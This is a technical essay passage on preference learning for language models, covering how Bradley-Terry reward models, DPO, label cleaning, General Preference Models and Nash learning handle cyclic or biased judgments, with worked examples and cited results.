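The Bradley-Terry fit chooses the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Suppose each answer has its own free score, and let p be the predicted probability that A wins a given comparison. Raising A's score slightly improves the log-probability of each comparison A won at a rate of 1 − p, and worsens that of each comparison it lost at a rate of p. At the best scores, these effects cancel:

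sum of (1 − p) over A's wins = sum of p over A's losses.

Adding p for each of A's wins to both sides gives

number of A's wins = sum of p over all of A's comparisons.

So each answer's total predicted wins equal its total observed wins, which Hamilton and colleagues call the retrodictive criterion. The prediction for any single pair can still be badly wrong.

This is why the three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively get equal scores. Suppose answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, 100 times each. Each answer then wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, which is the total that equal scores predict. Reversing every verdict would leave the totals and the scores unchanged, so the scores don't show the direction of the cycle.

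### The rarest comparison decides the ranking

Now suppose the dataset compares C with A only ten times, and C wins all ten. A has 100 wins in 110 comparisons, B has 100 in 200, and C has 10 in 110. The fitted scores are 2.21 for A, 0 for B and −2.21 for C. They predict 90.1 wins for A against B and 9.9 against C, which add up to the required 100. They also predict that A beats C 98.8% of the time, even though C won every direct comparison.

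B would rank first if A against B were the rare pair instead, and C would rank first if B against C were. The judge's preferences are the same in all three datasets, so the learned reward depends on how often the developers sampled each pair.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general version of this. Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In a simulation, they trained small networks on up to 131,072 comparisons. At that size, the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the true rates followed the Bradley-Terry model and 6.6 points when they did not. The scores were converging on the same target in both cases, so the extra error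 came from the mismatch between the model and the true rates, not from a lack of data.

Real preference data rarely contain a closed cycle of three answers because, as Sun and colleagues note, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. But cycles between kinds of answers can still distort the scores. If a reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of features that answers share, the same derivation shows that the total amount of each feature in the predicted winners must equal the total in the observed winners. This assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss, with no penalty on large weights. Suppose a judge prefers thorough answers to concise ones, concise to friendly, and friendly to thorough. A reward model trained on a dataset with few friendly–thorough pairs will learn to score thorough answers highest.

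A good Bradley-Terry fit also doesn't prove that the judge had a scale. Pukdee and colleagues show that the data follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly if the winning and losing answers to each prompt come independently from two separate sources. An answer's score is then the log of how many times more likely the winning source is than the losing source to write it. A developer who labels every answer from a strong model as better than every answer from a weak one gets data that fit the model exactly, even though nobody judged the answers.

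### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

The fit can also get the order wrong even when most labellers prefer the better option in every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, but some differences are easier to notice than others. In one version, labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. With 100 comparisons per pair, A collects 120 wins and B collects 128. The fit has to reproduce those totals, so it ranks B first.

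B has an obvious advantage over a weak opponent, while A's advantages are hidden. More comparisons would only measure the same three rates more precisely.

A mixture of orderings could produce nearly the same rates. If a judge ranks the answers ABC 60% of the time and BCA 40% of the time, A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B always beats C. Ranking B first is then easier to defend, because B never comes last and A does 40% of the time. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate the value of an answer from how much attention the labeller paid and from default tendencies, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. So we can't tell from the data whether the fitted ranking is a mistake or a sensible compromise.

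Xing measured how cyclic human preferences are in practice, using a subset of 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. The cyclic share of the log-odds was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations of a perfect Bradley-Terry population. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small. The result describes whole chatbots, with votes pooled over many prompts and people. Pooling can both create cycles and average them away, so I would not read the result as an estimate for individual answers.

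### Why the spacing of scores matters

Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to give any of three answers, and developers train it by reinforcement learning with a penalty weight β of 1. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the ideal trained model gives the best answer 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 4, the best answer's share rises to 94%, even though the answers are ranked in the same order.

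Changing β can't fully correct this, because it scales all the reward gaps by the same factor. With rewards of 0, 1 and 4, raising β to 2.5 brings the best answer back to 67%, but gives the worst answer 13% instead of 9%.

Best-of-n selection avoids the problem. It generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Four answers from the same starting model include the best of the three possible answers 80% of the time, and best-of-n then selects it under either set of rewards.

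The spacing of scores also affects how fast training works. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make training extremely slow. This happens when its scores have low variance over the answers that the language model is likely to write. Reinforcement learning makes above-average answers more likely, and if all the likely answers score nearly the same, none is far enough above average to be reinforced much.

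To test this, they treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained five ordinary reward models to imitate its preferences. They built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth model was perfectly accurate, while the other five ranked the language model's own answers correctly only 59% to 66% of the time. But its rewards had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. The researchers had first put all the rewards on a common scale, so multiplying the scores would not have closed this gap. When they used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did.

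After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial sixth model and doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best (0.94). With longer training, the gains from inaccurate reward models levelled off sooner, or the language model began to get worse. For best-of-n, the paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

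### DPO makes the same assumption

DPO fits the same formula to the same labels, but uses the language model's log-ratios in place of scores. On the balanced cycle, it would leave the relative probabilities of the three answers unchanged. On the unbalanced cycle, with β at 1, it would multiply the odds of A over C by 83, even though C won every comparison between them.

This calculation assumes that the language model can adjust each answer's probability independently, but one set of weights controls them all. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can cause reversals even if the judge has a perfect scale. In its example, three answers have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable parameter. Raising it makes the second-best answer more likely and the best one less likely. If nearly all the comparisons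 are between the second-best answer and the worst, DPO correctly learns that the second-best is better and raises the parameter. With β at 1 and equal starting probabilities, the best answer's probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward from 2 to 1.85.

Real language models have billions of parameters, so such a stark trade-off is unlikely. But the example shows that the choice of pairs can affect the result of DPO even when the labels are consistent.

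### Which failures does more data fix?

| Failure in the labels | More comparisons | Balancing the answer order |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles from noise around one scale | fix it | doesn't help |
| Systematic cycles | don't help | doesn't help |
| Constant position bias | don't help | fixes the ranking but not the spacing |
| Position bias that depends on content | don't help | doesn't reliably help |
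| Several orderings averaged together | don't help | doesn't help |

With enough data, noise doesn't distort the fitted scores. A Bradley-Terry judge that scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0 produces cycles in 13% of triples, but a fit to its win rates still recovers those scores. Deleting the cyclic triples would distort the fit. It would remove as many upsets as expected results, and therefore a larger share of the upsets, which were rarer to begin with. In the remaining triples, A beats B 76% of the time instead of 73%, and A beats C 94% of the time instead of 88%. A fit to these would space the scores 1.25 points apart instead of 1.

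When judgments form systematic cycles, more data only makes the reward model's compromise ranking more precise. Developers can choose the compromise deliberately by comparing all kinds of answers equally often, so that the ranking follows each kind's overall win rate, but it still can't represent the cycle.

Position bias is most dangerous when the order of the answers depends on their source. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first, and developers always put the new model's answer first. The new model then wins 73% of comparisons between equally good answers, and the reward model learns to add 1 to the reward for features that distinguish the new model's writing. Randomising the order fixes this, even if the judge compares each pair only once. The order is not an input to the reward model, so it learns from the average over both orders.

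The averaging still distorts the spacing. A bias as strong as Claude Haiku 4.5's shrinks a gap of 4 to 0.69 and a gap of 1 to 0.04. Lowering β to 0.17 would restore the effect of the larger gap, but a model choosing between two answers one point apart would then pick the better one only 56% of the time, instead of 73%. The answers a language model usually writes are probably close in quality, so strong position bias may shrink the differences that reinforcement learning depends on.

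Averaged orderings are harder to detect. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference-training methods, cites a result that types of annotator can't be identified from pairwise labels, and that this requires rankings of three or more answers. For example, an even split between the rankings ABC and CBA gives the same pairwise rates as an even split between BAC and CAB. Full rankings of the three answers distinguish the two cases, because B always comes second in the first and never in the other.

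### Removing cyclic preferences

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tested whether a judge gets better if its training data contain fewer circular preferences. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare 14 chatbots' answers to questions from AlpacaEval, showing each pair in both orders and treating reversed verdicts as ties. Their method then:

1. finds groups of answers in which a chain of preferences or ties leads from every answer to every other one and back;
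2. ranks the answers within each group by their number of wins;
3. keeps only the verdicts that agree with the resulting order.

This removed about 20% of the data. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on the full data and on the cleaned data, then tested both versions on answers from seven other chatbots. The share of answers in a circular group fell from 64.3% to 50.5%. In a narrower test, removing a random 20% of the data made almost no difference on average, so the improvement didn't come from the smaller dataset size.

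These percentages are far higher than the cycle rates in other studies because they count answers instead of triples, and because ties can complete a cycle. The ties also make it unclear what the cleaning fixed. When swapping the order of two answers in a group had reversed the verdict, the filter would usually keep one of the two conflicting labels and drop the other. Much of the gain could therefore come from reducing position bias rather than from removing real cycles.

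Agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of roughly four questions out of about 650. The teacher, Qwen2.5-Max, had 68.0% of its answers in circular groups but agreed with people 68.9% of the time, so the cleaned student was much more consistent than its teacher but slightly less accurate. An ordinary reward model would gain even less from this kind of consistency, since its scores can't be circular. Cleaning would have to make those scores more accurate, and Yu and colleagues didn't train a reward model to test whether it does.

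### Removing or correcting doubtful labels

Other researchers have looked for wrong labels without checking for cycles. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored the pairs in common DPO datasets with an independent reward model, which gave the rejected answer the higher score in a non-negligible share of them. In those pairs, the reward model may be wrong rather than the label.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning such data before training Llama 3 8B with DPO. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave to the trained models' answers, for two ways of finding doubtful labels. One asks GPT-4o to score both answers, and the other takes a majority vote of six public reward models.

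| Cleaning | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove the pair | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip the label | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority vote, remove the pair | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip the label | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs by majority vote was the only one of the 13 methods that scored higher than no cleaning on all four datasets. Overall, cleaning raised the score in 22 of 52 cases. Flipping labels usually did worse than removing pairs, which makes sense if many of the doubtful pairs are close calls, because flipping a close call replaces one overconfident label with another, while removing it loses little information.

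The success of the majority vote may be partly circular, since reward models both chose the data and graded the result. If the labels come from several orderings, the vote would also remove minority views along with mistakes. The remaining data would then fit a single scale better because some of the preferences are gone.

Random errors are easier to handle. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, giving less weight to labels that looked unreliable. A reward model scored its answers higher than those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of the time, respectively. Undoing the flips alone would have given 50%, so the weighting must also do something else, such as reducing the influence of labels that were already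 doubtful.

Random flips don't favour any particular kind of answer, so the correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh them, but a systematic cycle leaves no majority of correct labels to do this. None of these experiments added known cycles to the labels, which would be a more direct test. Researchers could start with three kinds of answers and labels from a known scale, make a growing share of the labels circular, and vary which kinds they compare most often. If the Bradley-Terry analysis carries over to large networks, the trained models should give different kinds of answers the highest scores, depending on which two kinds were compared least often.

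## Can preference training work without a single scale?

A reward model fitted to circular preferences can produce a ranking that depends on which answers the developers compared most often. Pairwise reward models such as PairRM avoid this by predicting the preference for each pair directly, without giving every answer a score. However, their predictions depend on the order of the answers, and comparing ten answers with one another takes 45 runs, or 90 if every pair appears in both orders.

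### From scores to angles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe a General Preference Model that avoids both problems. It reads each answer separately and gives it a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the smallest version the vector has two numbers, a and b, so we can draw it as an arrow. To compare answers A and B, the model:

1. reads the prompt with each answer in turn and produces an arrow of length 1 for each;
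2. calculates s = a_A × b_B − b_A × a_B;
3. multiplies s by a positive factor that depends only on the prompt;
4. applies the sigmoid to get the probability that A wins.

Swapping A and B changes s to −s. This property, called skew symmetry, makes the two answers' chances of winning add up to 1. If both arrows have length 1, s is the sine of the angle from A's arrow to B's.

Three arrows 120 degrees apart produce a cycle. With A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87), the formula gives s = 0.87 for A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the factor for the prompt is 1.6, each answer beats the next 80% of the time, a pattern no scalar reward can represent.

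The model can also represent an ordinary scale. If the arrows may have any length and b is 1 for every answer, s becomes a_A − a_B, which is the Bradley-Terry model. With arrows of length 1, answers close together on the circle almost fit a scale, because the sine of a small angle is nearly proportional to the angle. With wider spacing, win rates can depart from a scale without forming a cycle. For example, if the arrows for A, B and C are each 76 degrees from the next and the factor is 0.87, the win rates are 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C. No Bradley-Terry scores can produce these rates.

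Larger versions of the model use several pairs of numbers and add up the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough pairs, the model can reproduce any set of pairwise preferences. It still takes only ten runs of the model to compare ten answers.

### A policy that no alternative beats

When preferences are circular, no answer is best, so training needs a different target. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes training toward a policy, meaning a rule for how often to give each answer, that wins at least half its comparisons on average against any other policy. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. A classic theorem guarantees that such a policy exists.

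In the 80% cycle, the equilibrium is to give each of the three answers a third of the time. Against an opponent who always gives A, this policy wins 50% of comparisons when it gives A, 20% when it gives B, and 80% when it gives C, for an average of 50%. The average is the same against B and C. A policy that always gave one answer would lose 80% of its comparisons with one of the others.

If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium always gives that answer. In Xing's example, where Bradley-Terry ranks B first although most labellers prefer A to each of the others, Nash learning gives A. The equilibrium depends only on the win rates, not on how often each pair appears in the data, although the win rates of rare pairs are harder to estimate.

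The equilibrium policy can favour an answer with a mediocre average win rate. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, A has the highest average win rate. Yet the equilibrium policy chooses C two thirds of the time and A only a sixth, because a policy that chose A more often would lose to C.

Training toward an equilibrium can cycle. A model that mostly gives A learns to give C, which beats A, then B, which beats C, and then A again. Nash-MD, an algorithm by Munos and colleagues, reduces this cycling by training the model against a blend of its current version and the starting model. Each step starts from the blend and raises the probability of answers that often beat the blend's answers. Munos and colleagues prove that the model approaches the equilibrium of a game with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The proof assumes that training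 can set each answer's probability separately.

*S-SPPO* (2026) describes a simpler self-play method, SPPO. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each one beats the others. Training then raises the probability of answers that win more than half the time and lowers the probability of the rest. Zhang and colleagues' variant uses average log-odds instead of win rates.

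### What the guarantee is worth

A Nash policy wins half its comparisons according to the preference model, which may be wrong. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, work out how much those errors matter. They measure how far a policy is from equilibrium by a gap, where a gap of 0.2 means that some rival wins 60% of comparisons under the true preferences. Their method generates several answers, compares every pair and calculates an equilibrium mix. With enough answers, the gap is at most

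3 × ε × C,

where ε is the typical error in the predicted win rates and C is one divided by the probability of the least likely answer. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from the constant.

With three equally likely answers and typical errors of 5 percentage points, the gap is at most 0.45, so some rival could win up to 72.5% of comparisons. With a hundred equally likely answers, the formula gives a limit of 15, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't exceed 1. Real language models can write far more than a hundred answers. The theorem is therefore a good reason to worry about errors in the judge, but developers can't use it to predict how well a particular system will do.

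Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation. With 16 answers, Hosseini and colleagues' method needs 120 comparisons per prompt, while a reward model needs 16 scores. Nash training has to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, and it learns only about answers that the model writes. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses this by deliberately exploring other answers, and reports better results than RLHF and earlier Nash methods with the same amount of compute.

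Nash learning has a stronger theoretical case when the labels come from people who want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with personal utilities between 0 and 1, and examines what share of the best possible average utility each training method can guarantee. If users choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, no method that gets one comparison per user can guarantee more than about 39% of that best average.

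Nash learning reaches that limit. RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees. When training restricts how far the model can drift from its starting point, their worst case gets exponentially worse as users choose more decisively. These results are for the least favourable population of users, so they don't show which method would do better with typical users.

### Comparisons with scalar rewards

To test whether their General Preference Model can learn cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated on several qualities. They changed the criterion between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of these preferences, while Bradley-Terry reward models predicted 50% to 63%. These scalar models can get at most two of the three preferences in such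 a cycle right, so three of their four results were close to the ceiling of 67%, although the paper likens them to random guessing.

On RewardBench, the new model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Both of the new model's scores use the best of four vector sizes. RewardBench contains no cycles, so a scalar model could in principle get every pair right. The improvement must come from something other than the ability to represent cycles, such as easier training.

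The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B by self-play with each kind of model. The next table shows the AlpacaEval results after three rounds, with the scalar model's figure before the slash and the General Preference Model's after it.

| Size of preference model | Self-play target | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | win rates | 42.1% / 45.6% | 40.0% / 36.1% | 2,136 / 2,498 |
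| 2 billion | log-odds | 44.2% / 48.3% | 42.2% / 37.7% | 2,151 / 2,582 |
| 8 billion | win rates | 40.9% / 41.6% | 42.6% / 39.5% | 1,948 / 2,385 |
| 8 billion | log-odds | 38.6% / 41.5% | 40.4% / 39.0% | 1,969 / 3,249 |

In every row, the General Preference Model had the higher win rate before AlpacaEval corrected for length and the lower one after. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may prefer comprehensive answers more strongly. It may also have learned more of the labels' bias toward long answers. When they adjusted the training for length, the two models' length-controlled win rates were almost identical after one round (45.6% and 45.5%).

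Munos and colleagues compared Nash-MD with an RLHF baseline on summarising Reddit posts, using a large Google model as the judge. The best of six settings beat the baseline in 59.8% of comparisons, but the worst won only 28.4%, and plain self-play won 48.9%. The researchers warn that the comparison isn't fair, because the two methods relied on different models of preference. The best setting also beat every other trained model in the study, so there was no need for a mix of models.

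Some methods with "Nash" in their name don't use circular preferences in practice. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) introduced an algorithm that provably converges to the equilibrium and a practical version. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). In it, a language model rates each answer, the method pairs answers whose ratings differ by enough, and DPO trains on those pairs. This version can't learn a cycle because a single set of ratings can't contain one.

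The method still worked well. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. The gains likely came from generating fresh answers in each round and including good examples from GPT-4o. Removing those examples was one of three changes that each reduced performance by 6 to 10 points. GPT-4o also judged the results, which may have inflated the gains, and each result comes from a single run.

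Tsai and colleagues also cite AlpacaEval results of 44.7% for SimPO, which assumes a scalar reward, and 42.6% for INPO, which uses self-play with a pairwise preference model. The two started from different versions of Llama 3 8B, so the small difference is weak evidence about either approach. None of these benchmark results shows that a model improved because its training represented real cycles.

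### Keeping several reward functions

If a judge's choices come from several consistent orderings, developers can learn a reward function for each. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) do this for human annotators without knowing who gave which label. They want the share of reward functions that prefer an answer to match the share of annotators who do. They train one reward model on the vote shares, train the next on what the first got wrong, adjust the weights and repeat.

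On four datasets, mixtures of two to four reward models matched held-out vote shares better than any single deterministic ranking could, and the gains tapered off at around six models. But a deterministic ranking is easy to beat because it can't predict a split vote. If annotators split 70 to 30, it predicts 100 to 0, while a mixture of three reward functions can predict 67 to 33. A single noisy scale can predict the split too, since two Bradley-Terry scores 0.85 apart give 70 to 30. A better test compares the mixture with a noisy scale on new pairs, as Chawla and colleagues did for language models' choices.

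Mixtures can represent only cycles that meet the triangle condition. The 80% cycle breaks it, so it needs a model that predicts pairs directly.

Keeping the orderings separate is most useful when there is a way to tell which one applies. Suppose half the users value a brief answer at 10 and a detailed one at 0, and the other half do the opposite. Giving everyone the brief answer yields an average value of 5, while giving each user the kind they prefer yields 10. Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate language model on each reward function, then selecting one to suit the user, showing answers from all of them, or sampling one at random. Sampling would vary the answers in this example, but the average value would still be 5.

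Preserving every ordering makes less sense when the differences are mistakes. Chawla and colleagues distinguish plural values from "structured confusion", such as the conflicting rankings of Denver by population. Developers should correct such errors instead of training a model to reproduce them.

### Would a richer model learn the errors?

The main objection to all these methods is that a judge's cycles may be mostly noise or position bias. A scalar reward filters out some of this error because it can't represent a cycle, while a richer model may learn the error.

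The filter helps when real cycles are small compared with the noise in the judgments. Scoring ten answers means estimating nine independent quantities, while a table of separate preferences has 45. If every pair's log-odds are equally noisy, the table picks up five times as much noise as the scores do. With 20 judgments per pair and win rates near 50%, the table is more accurate overall only if the cyclic part is larger than about 0.4 in log-odds, enough to turn an even match into 60–40. With 200 judgments per pair, the threshold falls to about 0.13, or 53–47. Neural networks share information between similar pairs, so they may need fewer judgments of each.

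Small errors can also change a Nash policy greatly. In the earlier example, A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. If C now beats A only 51% of the time, the equilibrium gives A 20% of the time. If the estimate for C against A falls to 49%, the equilibrium always gives A. Munos and colleagues argue that a Nash policy is less sensitive to small changes than a scalar-trained one, but this is true of their example, not in general. The switch to A has little effect on the win rate, because always giving A would lose to C only 51% of the time. It could have a large effect on quality if C is a bad answer that beats A through a quirk of the judge.

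But a scalar reward doesn't reliably remove errors either. It turns a systematic cycle into a ranking that depends on which pairs the developers sampled, and it learns any bias that consistently favours one kind of answer, such as longer ones. More data reduces random noise in both kinds of model. The General Preference Model also doesn't take the order of the answers as input, so if developers randomise the order, a constant position bias can't create a cycle among answers with a true scale. Models that process both answers together are more exposed to position bias, and Zhang and colleagues note that shuffling the answers in training doesn't make these models' predictions independent of order.

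This reply is convincing for random noise and constant position bias. It fails for errors that depend on the particular pair, such as those a judge makes when it changes its criteria for no good reason. A richer model will learn these errors too. Testing it on more of the same judge's verdicts won't reveal this, because predicting the judge's mistakes raises the model's score. Developers also need to check the model's predictions against people's judgments or known facts.

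### Choosing a method for a particular judge

Whether to use a single scale or a richer preference model should depend first on what the judge is for. A cycle can be correct if the judge predicts what most people prefer, but not if it estimates quality. If a judge of quality has stable cycles, improving the judge would help more than using a richer preference model. Further evidence should come from repeating the judgments with the same prompt and the responses in both orders.

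| Evidence about the judge | Suggested approach |
|---|---|
| Departures from one scale are no larger than noise would produce | one reward model |
| Win rates don't fit one scale, but one answer beats all the others | a pairwise preference model, with Nash learning |
| Several orderings predict new pairs better, and users or contexts determine which applies | several reward functions |
| Stable cycles break the triangle condition and match the preferences of the people the judge represents | a pairwise preference model, with Nash learning |
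| Stable cycles conflict with known differences in quality | a better judge or corrected labels |

The judges studied so far mostly belong in the first row, or haven't had the tests that would place them elsewhere. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts almost never formed a cycle if they stayed the same when the order of the answers changed. A single reward model trained on order-balanced labels is therefore a sensible default.

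Testing that default takes much less work than replacing it. Comparing each pair in 200 triples of similar answers ten times in each order takes 12,000 judgments, while Tsai and colleagues' training data had nearly 64,000 prompts, each with several answers to rate. Some triples should be designed to provoke cycles, such as answers that trade accuracy against clarity in small steps.
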